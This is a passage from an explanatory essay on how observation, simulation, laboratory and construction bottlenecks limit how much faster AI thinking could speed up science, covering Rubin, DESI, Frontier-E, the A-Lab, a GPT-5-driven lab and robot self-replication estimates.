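Light arrives as particles called photons, and the number that reach a telescope varies at random. If an average of *N* photons from a galaxy reach the telescope during an observation, the actual count typically differs from *N* by about √*N*, or a fraction 1/√*N* of the total. With 100 photons, the galaxy's brightness is uncertain by 10 per cent, and with 10,000 photons by 1 per cent. The number of photons grows with the mirror's area and the observing time, so halving this error takes a mirror twice as wide or four times as much time. Better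 analysis can reduce other errors, but it can't increase the number of photons collected.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which has an 8.4-metre mirror, began a ten-year survey on 30 June 2026. The US Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026) reports that it took 20 years to reach that point and that the telescope will cover the whole southern sky every few nights. According to Space Daily's *A camera the size of a small car* (2026), the observatory takes a new image every 40 seconds and can send up to seven million alerts a night about objects that have moved or changed. By early December 2026, about 4 per cent of the survey's ten years had passed.

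Rubin should photograph each part of the sky about 800 times. Combining them makes the random error about 28 times smaller than in a single image. After one year, with 80 images, the error would be about three times as large as at the end of the survey.

A fast thinker could make good use of the alerts. A person who spent one minute on each of seven million alerts would need 13 years without sleep, while a machine a million times faster would need seven minutes. It could then point other telescopes at an exploding star while the star was still getting brighter, but the star would still take weeks to fade. Ten copies of Rubin could collect ten years' worth of light in one year, but someone would have to build them first, and they would see only one year of a distant comet's motion.

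The Dark Energy Survey, which used another telescope in Chile, is far enough along to show how much of such a project is thinking. Scientists first imagined it 25 years ago, according to Astronomy's *Dark Energy Survey releases Year 6 results*. It observed the sky for five years and four months, from August 2013 to January 2019. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported its final results in November 2026, almost eight years after the observing ended. If the analysis had taken no time, the project would have been 2.5 times as fast counting from the first observations, but only about 1.4 times as fast counting from the original idea. Both figures count all of the analysis as thinking, although some of it was computing.

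Some instruments have to be enormous. The European Space Agency is building LISA, three spacecraft that will fly 2.5 million kilometres apart to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as mergers of giant black holes. Lasers will measure the tiny changes these waves cause in the distances between the spacecraft. A wave that stretches space by one part in a hundred billion billion would change those distances by 25 trillionths of a metre. The same wave would change the length of a four-kilometre detector on Earth by 625,000 times less. Ground vibrations would also drown out the signal, because these waves oscillate so slowly.

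The European Space Agency approved construction of LISA in January 2024 and plans to launch it in the mid-2030s. The spacecraft will then take about a year and a half to reach their positions and collect measurements for about four and a half years. A fast-thinking AI could write the analysis software today, but no archive contains measurements of the gravitational waves that LISA is meant to detect.

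### Cosmic variance

Even with a perfect telescope, cosmologists could observe only one universe, which limits what they can learn from the cosmic microwave background, or CMB. The CMB is the oldest light that telescopes can detect, dating from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Some patches of it are slightly warmer than others, and cosmologists sort the pattern by patch size, using a number called the *multipole*, *l*. Patches at multipole *l* are about 180/*l* degrees across.

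Theories don't predict where the warm patches will be. They predict how strong the pattern should be on average at each size, in the way that probability theory predicts the average of many dice throws. At multipole *l*, the sky provides only 2*l* + 1 independent numbers. To estimate the strength, cosmologists square these numbers and take the average. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the variance of each square is twice the square of its average value. Averaging 2*l* + 1 of them divides the variance by 2*l* + 1, so the relative uncertainty is

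√(2 / (2l + 1))

| Multipole l | Size of patches | Independent numbers | Uncertainty in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 18° | 21 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.8° | 201 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.18° | 2,001 | 3.2% |

This uncertainty, called *cosmic variance*, doesn't depend on how good the telescope or the theorist is. The Planck satellite's temperature measurements have already reached this limit over most of the range in the table. At *l* = 2, Planck found a pattern only about a fifth as strong as the standard theory predicts. If the theory is right, a pattern at least that weak would appear by chance in roughly one universe in 25. The measurement could be a clue to new physics or an accident, and a million years of thinking would not add to the five numbers it is based on.

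Cleverness can help a little. In 1997 cosmologists proposed observing CMB light that had scattered off gas in distant clusters of galaxies. The polarisation of the scattered light depends on the pattern at *l* = 2 as it looked from each cluster, so it would provide some extra, partly independent numbers. Using the idea still requires very sensitive new observations.

### Dark energy

In 1998 astronomers studying exploding stars, or supernovas, found evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the unknown cause *dark energy*. In the simplest theory it is a cosmological constant, with a density that never changes. Other theories let it grow stronger or weaker over time. Cosmologists describe it by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and often use the formula

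w = w₀ + (1 − a)wₐ

where *a* is the size of the universe compared with today. A cosmological constant has *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) tests these theories by measuring how the universe has expanded. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 500 million light-years apart than a little nearer or farther. Cosmologists use this distance as a ruler. They measure how large it appears at different distances from Earth to work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

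DESI sits on a four-metre telescope in Arizona. *The Largest 3D Map of the Universe Is Shaking Cosmology* (Lee, 2026) describes how 5,000 small robots each move the tip of an optical fibre to the position of a galaxy. The instrument collects light for roughly 20 minutes, then moves on to new targets (EarthSky, *DESI’s 3D map of the universe is complete!*, 2026). Its first five-year survey, which ended in April 2026, covered more than 47 million galaxies and quasars (very bright galaxy centres) and 20 million stars. At 5,000 targets per exposure, that takes at least 13,400 exposures, or about 560 eight-hour nights. The real survey took longer because of clouds, moonlight and targets that needed several exposures. More telescopes could have shared the work, since collecting one galaxy's light doesn't depend on collecting another's.

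Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 14 million galaxies and quasars from DESI's first three years in *DESI DR2 Results II*. Combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the data favoured changing dark energy over a cosmological constant at 3.1 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result is from what chance would usually produce. Fermilab, an American physics laboratory that helped build DESI, says that a 3-sigma result has a 0.3 per cent chance of being a fluke, and that many such results have faded as more data came in. Physicists usually require 5 sigma, about one chance in 1.7 million, before announcing a discovery.

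The evidence has since become slightly weaker. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same three years of observations in a different way, and *Supernovae Unite* (2026) combined two large collections of supernovas.

| Analysis | Preference for changing dark energy, with the CMB | With the CMB and supernovas |
|---|---|---|
| Abdul Karim and colleagues, March 2025 | 3.1 sigma | 2.8 to 4.2 sigma |
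| Adame and colleagues, summer 2026 | 2.7 sigma | 3.0 to 3.5 sigma |
| *Supernovae Unite*, September 2026 | – | 2.5 to 3.1 sigma |

The ranges in the first two rows come from different collections of supernovas, and the range in the last row comes from two ways of calculating the significance. *Supernovae Unite* also reports that a third method, which penalises a theory for extra adjustable numbers, gives only a weak preference for dark energy that changes over time.

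A faster theorist would not settle the matter, because theorists already have explanations for a constant and for many kinds of change. They lack data, as Amodei says of particle physics. If the effect is real and the errors are random, the significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so going from 3.2 to 5 sigma would take about 2.4 times as much data of every kind.

Some of that data already exists. The full DESI map has two more years of observations than Abdul Karim and colleagues used, and Lee expects cosmologists to spend months to years analysing it. A fast-thinking AI system could save most of that time, but it would then have to wait for new observations. Berkeley Lab's *DESI completes planned 3D map of the universe and continues exploring* says the instrument will keep observing into 2028, partly because of the hints that dark energy changes.

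### Getting more from old observations

Adame and colleagues' method is a good example of what thought can get out of existing data. On its way to Earth, light from a distant quasar passes through clouds of hydrogen, and each cloud absorbs a narrow band of it. The resulting dark lines, called the *Lyman-alpha forest*, show where the gas was along the light's path. Structures in the gas have no preferred direction, so on average they should be as long as they are wide. If the observations are converted into distances using the wrong expansion history, the structures come out stretched or squashed, so cosmologists can find the right history by checking which one makes the structures look round.

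The 2025 analysis of these three years of data looked for this distortion only in the 500-million-light-year ruler. Adame and colleagues looked for it in the pattern of the gas over a wide range of distances, as researchers had already done with DESI's smaller first data release. This reduced the uncertainty in the ratio between distances across the sky and distances along the line of sight from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent. DESI would have needed about 3.3 times as much data, or ten years of observing instead of three, to gain as much by collecting more light. Its designers had hoped to measure each of these two distances to about 0.9 per cent after five years, and this method measured them to 0.84 and 0.77 per cent with three years of data.

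The gain was much smaller for the main question. Combined with the CMB and supernovas, the new analysis improved a standard measure of how tightly the data constrain *w*₀ and *w*ₐ by 4 per cent. The Lyman-alpha forest shows the universe more than ten billion years ago, when dark energy had little effect, so getting more out of it doesn't make up for a shortage of other kinds of observation.

*Supernovae Unite* made a larger difference to the dark energy measurement. It applied the same methods to both collections, which together contain 2,884 likely supernovas, and re-estimated the masses of almost all the galaxies they belong to. This reduced the range of allowed values of *w*₀ and *w*ₐ by about 30 per cent compared with an earlier combination of data. Since that range shrinks roughly in proportion to the amount of data, the improvement is similar to having 1.4 times as much data.

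Better analysis can also show that a result was less certain than it seemed. In 2025, estimates of how much matter the universe contains differed by 2.9 sigma between DESI's galaxies and the Dark Energy Survey's supernovas. After researchers recalibrated the supernova measurements, the difference fell to 1.9 sigma. A faster thinker might have found the calibration problem sooner and saved theorists from trying to explain a difference that came partly from an error.

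Sometimes an archive contains something nobody has noticed. In 2007, astronomers going through recordings made in 2001 by an Australian radio telescope found a powerful flash lasting a few thousandths of a second. It was the first known fast radio burst. A machine that could examine every recording as it came in might have found it six years earlier. To learn what causes such bursts, astronomers then needed new observations to detect many more of them and find out which galaxies they came from.

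All these gains came from information already in the data. The amount that remains is hard to know in advance, but it is finite. Once an analysis has used all the information the light contains about a question, further analysis can only confirm the result.

### Simulating a universe

Adame and colleagues first tested their method on simulated skies, where they knew the right answer. Cosmologists also use simulations to work out what a theory predicts, because the equations for billions of galaxies pulling on one another are too complicated to solve on paper.

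A simulation represents matter as particles and moves them forward in short time steps. In a simple version that ignores the expansion of the universe, the computer adds up the gravitational pull *g* on each particle and calculates

new velocity = old velocity + g × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

where Δ*t* is the length of the step. The pull depends on where all the other particles are, so the computer can't begin the second step until it has finished the first. Thousands of processors can share the particles within one step, but the steps themselves are serial. Adding processors helps until they spend most of their time exchanging results.

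One of the largest simulations so far is Frontier-E, which researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States described in 2025. It followed four trillion particles, including both gas and dark matter. It ran on the Frontier supercomputer for just over a week and produced more than 100 million gigabytes of data. Frontier processed 46.6 billion particles a second, so one pass through all of them took about 86 seconds. An AI system that thinks a million times faster would wait 2.7 subjective years for each pass and more than 19,000 for the whole run.

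Still, a week is short compared with the time people spend on such a project. If a team needs two years to write the program and interpret the results, and the run takes one week, a machine that did the thinking instantly would finish the project about 100 times faster. The speedup would be much smaller if the team had to correct mistakes and rerun the simulation, because each rerun would add a week.

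Thinking can also make the simulation faster. Calculating the gravitational pull between every pair of four trillion particles would take about 8 trillion trillion calculations per step. In the 1980s, researchers found that a distant group of particles can be treated almost as a single heavy one. Methods based on this idea need billions of times fewer calculations, a larger gain than any faster chip could have provided. A fast-thinking AI would have plenty of time to look for the next improvement of this kind, but it would be unlikely to find another as large.

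### Emulators

An *emulator* is a fast statistical model trained on the output of a slow simulation and used in its place. *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* (Lynch, 2026) describes an ocean emulator called Samudra. It can simulate about 1,000 years of ocean currents a day on a single graphics processor, compared with 12 years a day for earlier models. The article calls Samudra 1,000 times faster, but the rates it gives work out to about 83 times.

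Any estimate of the time an emulator saves has to count the slow simulations that provide its training data. Suppose an ocean emulator needs 600 simulated years for training, which take the slow model 50 days to produce. If researchers then want to run 10,000 years of experiments, the slow model would need 833 days. The emulator would need 10 days, or 60 including the training data, so the whole job would be at most 14 times faster, because the training itself also takes time. For a single 100-year run, building the emulator would take longer than using the slow model.

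In cosmology, emulators are most useful when researchers need to test many possible universes. The Mira-Titan emulator was trained on 111 simulations with about 33 billion particles each. Given eight numbers that describe a universe, such as its amount of matter and the values of *w*₀ and *w*ₐ, it predicts how strongly matter clumps together, to within 2 or 3 per cent. If each simulation took a day and they ran one at a time, producing the training data would take 111 days, while simulating 100,000 possible universes directly would take about 270 years. DESI's researchers also use an emulator to find which universes fit the pattern of the Lyman-alpha forest.

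Emulators become unreliable outside the range of their training data. A theorist can't test a new theory of gravity with Mira-Titan until someone runs new simulations, because none of the existing 111 used that theory. An emulator also reproduces the errors of the simulation it was trained on. According to conference talk notes in Lynch's article, Samudra is sensitive to its starting conditions, doesn't capture all the physics, and can't yet be used to explain why the ocean absorbs 90 per cent of excess heat.

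Even a perfect simulation could not replace DESI. A cosmologist could simulate one universe with a cosmological constant and another in which dark energy weakens, and calculate exactly how their galaxies would differ, but would still need measurements of real galaxies to find out which universe matches ours. Simulations can show which measurements would best distinguish the two, so that astronomers don't spend years on a survey that can't tell them apart.

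### Chaos

How far ahead anyone can forecast a chaotic system depends on how fast its errors grow. If the error starts at δ₀ and grows exponentially at a rate λ, then after a time *t* it is δ₀e^(λt). A forecast is useful until the error reaches some largest acceptable size Δ, which happens at

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, making the first measurement a million times more precise adds only a fixed amount to *T*, about 14/λ.

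The Solar System is chaotic over very long periods. The French astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow about tenfold every ten million years, reaching 150 million kilometres after 100 million years. That is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so nobody could predict where on its orbit the Earth would be by then. If astronomers knew the Earth's position a million times more precisely, to within 15 thousandths of a millimetre, the forecast would last for 160 million years instead of 100 million.

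The same formula applies to a fast thinker, because it cannot deduce the missing digits of a measurement. But it could choose a different question. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day 50 years from now, but climate scientists can estimate the average temperature of that decade, because it depends much less on the exact starting conditions. Cosmologists mostly ask questions of the second kind. They want a simulation to produce the right numbers of galaxies with the right spacing, but don't need each one to match the position of a real galaxy. Chaos is therefore a smaller obstacle in cosmology than in weather forecasting, while a shortage of observations is a larger one.

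### Processes without shortcuts

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues for a more general limit, which he calls *computational irreducibility*. He treats every natural process as a computation. In his view, most processes that aren't obviously simple are as computationally sophisticated as any brain or AI system that tries to predict them. The predictor therefore can't count on jumping ahead to the result, and has to work through about as many steps as the process itself.

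Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule. In one of them, *rule 90*, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the step before. A computer that started from a single black cell and followed the rule for a million steps would need hundreds of billions of cell updates to find the colour of a cell near the middle. But rule 90 has a shortcut, because its black cells match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. Anyone who knows this can find the colour by comparing two 20-digit binary numbers. *Rule 30* is almost as simple, but the cell's own colour also matters, and the pattern looks random. Wolfram expects nobody to find such a shortcut for it.

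Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts by itself. He trained a network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. It did well where the pattern was simple, but was usually only roughly right where it was complicated. The test is weak evidence about what a very capable AI system could do, because the network was tiny by today's standards and learned to continue patterns, whereas the person who found the shortcut for rule 90 reasoned about the rule.

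Nobody has shown that Wolfram's hypothesis that nearly all complicated processes are equally sophisticated holds for a galaxy or a cell. He concedes that every irreducible process has "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict with little effort, and says that science mostly deals with these. An engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Emulators work for the same reason. Samudra is accurate enough for many questions even though it doesn't reproduce every step of the slow ocean model. If Wolfram is right, a fast thinker could never predict everything, but it might find many more of these pockets than people have.

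Irreducibility also sets a minimum number of steps, not how long they take. Frontier-E had to go through its steps in order, yet it covered nearly 14 billion years in a week, hundreds of billions of times faster than the real universe. It could run that fast because each of its particles represented far more matter than a star, which was detailed enough to study how galaxies cluster but not how planets form. To check whether such a simplification is good enough, researchers usually compare the simulation with a more detailed one of a small region, then compare both with telescope observations.

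## Robots: running laboratories and building equipment

Much of the waiting in neuroscience and cosmology is for physical work, such as slicing tissue or building spacecraft. Robots could do some of this work faster than people, but mechanics limits how fast anything can move. The quickest way to move a part a distance *d* and stop it there is to accelerate for the first half of the distance and brake for the second. At an acceleration *a*, each half takes √(*d*/*a*), so the whole move takes

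t = 2√(d/a)

A robot that moves a part one metre, speeding up for the first half and braking for the second, takes 0.63 seconds at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of a falling stone. Halving the time takes four times the acceleration, and cutting it a millionfold takes a trillion times the acceleration. The part would then pass the halfway point at about 3,000 kilometres a second, or 1 per cent of the speed of light. Nothing solid could survive that acceleration. A ten-centimetre bar of strong steel, pushed from one end, would start to give way at roughly 130,000 times the acceleration of gravity, so it could make the move at most about 360 times faster.

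Smaller machines can work faster. At a given acceleration, the stress inside a part is proportional to its length, so a part a tenth as long can withstand ten times the acceleration. If it also moves a tenth as far, the move takes a tenth of the time. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's estimate that an assembler's arm, fifty million times shorter than a human arm, could move back and forth about fifty million times as often.

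This helps little with constructing a building, because the tip of the tiny arm moves no faster than a human hand, and steel and concrete have to cross a full-sized site. Still, ordinary machines move much more slowly than the mechanical limit allows. A load that sped up and slowed down at the acceleration of a falling stone could rise 50 metres and stop in 4.5 seconds. A tower crane takes half a minute or more, partly to keep the load from swinging.

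### The A-Lab

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. A machine weighs out the ingredients and mixes them for nine minutes. A robot arm loads the samples into one of four furnaces, each of which holds eight. Once the samples have been heated and cooled, another arm takes them to an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan, and software works out from the scan which compounds have formed. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, the software chooses another recipe.

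In 17 days, the A-Lab tried to make 57 compounds using 353 recipes, and succeeded with 36. Heating takes up most of the time for each recipe. The furnace warms to 300 degrees Celsius at two degrees a minute, then heats faster to its final temperature and stays there for four hours. A sample spends about seven hours in the furnace before it starts to cool, and choosing the recipe a million times faster would not shorten that.

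Less heating would probably have produced fewer compounds. Szymanski and colleagues blame slow reactions for 11 of the 17 clear failures. When they reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more of the compounds formed.

The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton and University College London, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which two elements share the same positions at random, while the predicted compounds had each element in its own position. The two often look the same in X-ray scans, and they found the automatic analysis unreliable.

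In a later correction to the paper, Szymanski and colleagues said that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They rechecked 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. They counted partly disordered versions of a compound as successes, so the correction addresses a different question from the one Leeman and colleagues raised. The argument over what the robots had made in 17 days lasted about two years.

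Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work can stop until a graduate student answers an alert. A recipe that needs seven hours of heating takes seven hours whether a robot or a person loads the furnace, so most of the speedup presumably comes from handling many samples and running day and night.

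### GPT-5 in a biology laboratory

In February 2026 OpenAI and the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published one of the largest experiments of this kind. They used the language model GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells. The method mixes the contents of burst bacteria with DNA, salts and other ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the many ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

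GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures four times. Ginkgo's robots filled the wells, kept them at 30 degrees, usually for 20 hours, and measured how much of a glowing test protein had formed. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698.

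Testing 36,000 mixtures one after another, at 20 hours each, would take 82 years. Running tests in parallel made the project possible, but each test still took 20 hours. The project had six rounds, so incubation would have taken only five days in total if the laboratory could have run all of each round's plates at once. If it could also have done everything else instantly, the project would have been about 36 times faster.

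People did a lot of work during the rest of the six months. They wrote the instructions for the robots, grew the bacteria, prepared and loaded the ingredients, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and changed some solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. A faster model could have given better instructions for this work, but people would still have had to do it.

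Smith and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and they also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Results then improved sharply, but they had no second set of experiments to separate the effects of these changes. The best mixtures were also specific to the test protein. When they tried one of them on 12 other proteins, only six formed in amounts large enough to see with a standard test.

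### Better choices, longer hours and shorter experiments

Other studies do measure the gain from choosing experiments well. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of laboratories in which software picks the experiments. It defines the *acceleration factor* as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. The median was 6. In one simulated search for a way to make palladium films, 100 well-chosen experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones.

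The reference method was usually random choice. A good chemist would presumably beat that, so the gain over people is probably smaller. Fewer experiments also don't always take less time, because the laboratory may have to wait for one result before choosing the next test, as in the search for the contaminated bottle.

A robot that works nights and weekends has 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a person who works 40. The gain is smaller when the experiment already runs overnight. A person who starts one 20-hour incubation every weekday morning completes five a week, while a robot that starts each one as soon as the previous one ends completes 8.4, or 1.7 times as many.

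Shortening the experiment itself is harder. Ginkgo incubated some plates for six hours with shaking and others for 20 hours without it, depending on which machine was free. Warming a reaction also speeds it up, roughly doubling its rate for every 10°C by a common rule of thumb. A millionfold speedup takes about 20 doublings, so a reaction that normally runs at 30°C would have to run at 230°C, which would destroy the proteins it depends on.

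A laboratory that ran one-sixth as many experiments, operated for 4.2 times as many hours and shortened incubations by a factor of 3.3 would be about 80 times faster if it got the full benefit of all three changes. Few projects could achieve this, because choosing experiments better often means waiting for one result before choosing the next, and long incubations already run overnight.

Thinking can do more to shorten the setup of a new kind of experiment. Most robotic laboratories can run only the procedures that engineers have built for them. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents AI agents that plan a laboratory's layout, build a simulated copy of it, and use that copy to develop new skills for the robots before trying them on the real ones. In a test, the system made quantum dots, which are tiny crystals that glow. The agents worked out how to coordinate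 19 robotic stages, but the 96 samples then had to sit at 60 degrees for eight hours.

### Chip factories, data centres and a collider

New laboratories and instruments also have to be built. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona factory from the start of construction in April 2021 to mass production in late 2024. Its first Japanese factory took about two years and eight months. TSMC blamed delays in Arizona on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment. The builders in Japan worked around the clock.

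After a chip factory's building is finished, engineers still need months to assemble and test the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which arrive in hundreds of crates. A silicon wafer then takes about three months to pass through more than a thousand steps. If the finished chips don't work, engineers can change an early step, but they have to wait for new wafers to go through the remaining steps. A fast-thinking AI might learn more from measurements along the way, and so need fewer rounds of changes.

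Data centres can be built faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 graphics processors in Memphis in 122 days, whereas large data centres often take two years or more. The company saved time by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for enough power from the grid. Much of the usual wait is for grid connections, permits and large transformers, so a company with enough money and official help can avoid part of it.

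The Large Hadron Collider took much longer. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved it in December 1994, and the first beam circulated in September 2008, even though the 27-kilometre tunnel already existed. Manufacturers had to make 1,232 main magnets, each 15 metres long, and CERN had to test and install them. Cooling a section of the ring almost to absolute zero takes several weeks. Nine days after the first beam, a faulty electrical connection caused a helium leak that damaged dozens of magnets, and repairs took more than a year. Better checking might have caught the fault, but any design would have needed time to cool the magnets.

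Builders can avoid some physical delays by changing the method. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, because cement keeps reacting with water for weeks. Factories that make concrete parts use steam to speed up the reaction, and can take a part out of its mould the next day. In 2015 a Chinese company put up a 57-storey tower in 19 working days, using modules that had already taken four and a half months to make.

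Today's construction robots mostly do one job each, such as laying bricks, drilling holes in ceilings or printing the outlines of rooms on a concrete floor. The makers of SAM, an American bricklaying robot, said it could make a bricklayer three to five times as productive. If bricklaying takes up 5 per cent of a building's schedule, doing it five times as fast shortens the schedule by only 4 per cent. A much larger gain would require robots that can do nearly every job on the site, and enough of them to work on many parts of the building at once.

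### Robots that build robots

Robots could multiply very quickly if they built more robots. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. That would take 20 years at one doubling a year, or 20 months at one a month.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates the doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their factories and machines each year, so they would need two years to replace them. AI might make them two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But doubling that fast would require building new factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years. After allowing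 for this, and for cheaper design and management, Forethought again estimates about a year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Forethought also expects robots to become easier to make with experience, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number, starting from one doubling a year, a millionfold increase takes about six years instead of 20. The first four doublings take more than half of that time, so even very fast growth later makes little difference to the total.

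Forethought uses animals as a guide to the fastest possible doubling time. Rats can double in number in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, lorentz manifold, thinks better engineering could make ordinary industry double faster than current estimates suggest, but objects that microbes copying themselves quickly doesn't mean tiny machines would too. Animals are also an imperfect comparison because they don't need a chip factory to reproduce.

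Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes an older proposal for solar-powered machines that would copy themselves out of desert soil and double every six months. At that rate, a colony the size of a football field would cover an area the size of Delaware in ten years, after 20 doublings, and the mainland United States in about 15 years. The article's claim that the colony could cover the continent in ten years is therefore too optimistic.

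### The energy to build a solar panel

A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself until its panels have collected enough energy to make new ones. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates how long that would take. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and supplies 10 megajoules a day, it takes ten days to supply the energy used to make it. A system of such panels could double in about seven days at best, because new panels would supply energy for making more panels during that time.

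Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder's design is a thin plastic film that lasts only a year and that robots roll out on the ground. Two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, produce the electricity. The whole system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, generates as much energy as was used to make it in 10.4 days.

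The factories take energy to build as well. For this version, Binder's calculation comes down to

10.4g + 154g² = 1

where *g* is the growth rate per day. The first term covers the panels, batteries and power lines, and the second covers the factories. Its share rises with *g*, because in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have produced little so far. The solution is *g* = 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. Delays in making materials and building the factories raise that to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain.

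Parts of the design are unproven. Its battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have tested that type for only hundreds of hours. The calculation also covers only energy, and Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles might set a tighter limit. His figures for the present American economy suggest that energy matters less than the solar design implies. With free robot labour and current production methods, the economy could double in about seven months at best. Making all energy free would cut that only to five and a half months, because the supply of machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, gives an estimate of roughly one doubling a year for the whole economy.

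| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time for a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Latest actual doubling of the world's robots | 6 years | 120 years |
| Forethought, first self-copying robots | 1 year | 20 years |
| Discover, desert machines | 6 months | 10 years |
| Rats in good conditions | 6 weeks | 2.3 years |
| Binder, solar power with factories and delays | 16 days | 10.5 months |

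Having a million times more robots can raise throughput by up to a millionfold, but a sample that needs eight hours at 60 degrees still needs eight hours. The benefit to a project depends on whether it is short of equipment. For example, five microscopes would take about 270 years to photograph a whole mouse brain. If the number of microscopes doubled every year, and each new one started work at once, the job would take under eight years. With a doubling every month, it would take about 11 months.

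### Estimating one technology at a time

Growth rates don't show how long any particular machine would take to develop. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published in July 2026 by the American research institute Epoch AI, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how difficult specific technologies are. It proposes that a few researchers choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself. They would then state their assumptions about the AI, including how many systems there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and estimate how much time or what resources those systems would need to develop the technology.

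Binder's work is the only public example Epoch AI can name. Earlier engineers have planned future technologies in detail, but they did not ask how much sooner many AI workers could build them, or what would change if those workers thought a hundred times faster.

Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain for such plans by pointing out that some have worked. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples to make the point. This example also shows how hard the final step is, since Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that such a rocket was possible but not how long it would take.

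Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests first considering a billion AI systems that merely match the best human experts. If researchers can show that these systems could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If researchers find no workable plan, that would prove less, because a smarter system might find one they missed.

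## Pure mathematics: research without experiments

Pure mathematicians don't need experiments, whereas a chemist who thinks a million times faster than a person still has to wait seven hours for the furnace. Mathematicians start from *axioms*, statements they agree to assume, and derive theorems from them by logic. Kelly's objection that existing data lacks some facts has little force here, because the axioms already imply a theorem before anyone finds the proof. If thinking a million times faster makes research anything like a million times faster in any field, it should do so in pure mathematics. Duraisamy supposed that AI could speed up 90 per cent of the work, which would limit the research speedup to a factor of ten. By late 2026, AI systems had proved enough theorems to give a better idea of what the rest of the work consists of.

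### Proofs that a computer can check

Traditionally, experts check a proof by reading it, which can take months or years. Programs have been able to check proofs since 1967, when the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created Automath (Hariharan 2026, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*). The best-known such program today is Lean. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean's programming language, and a small core program, the *kernel*, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A shared library called Mathlib supplies definitions and theorems that people have already vetted.

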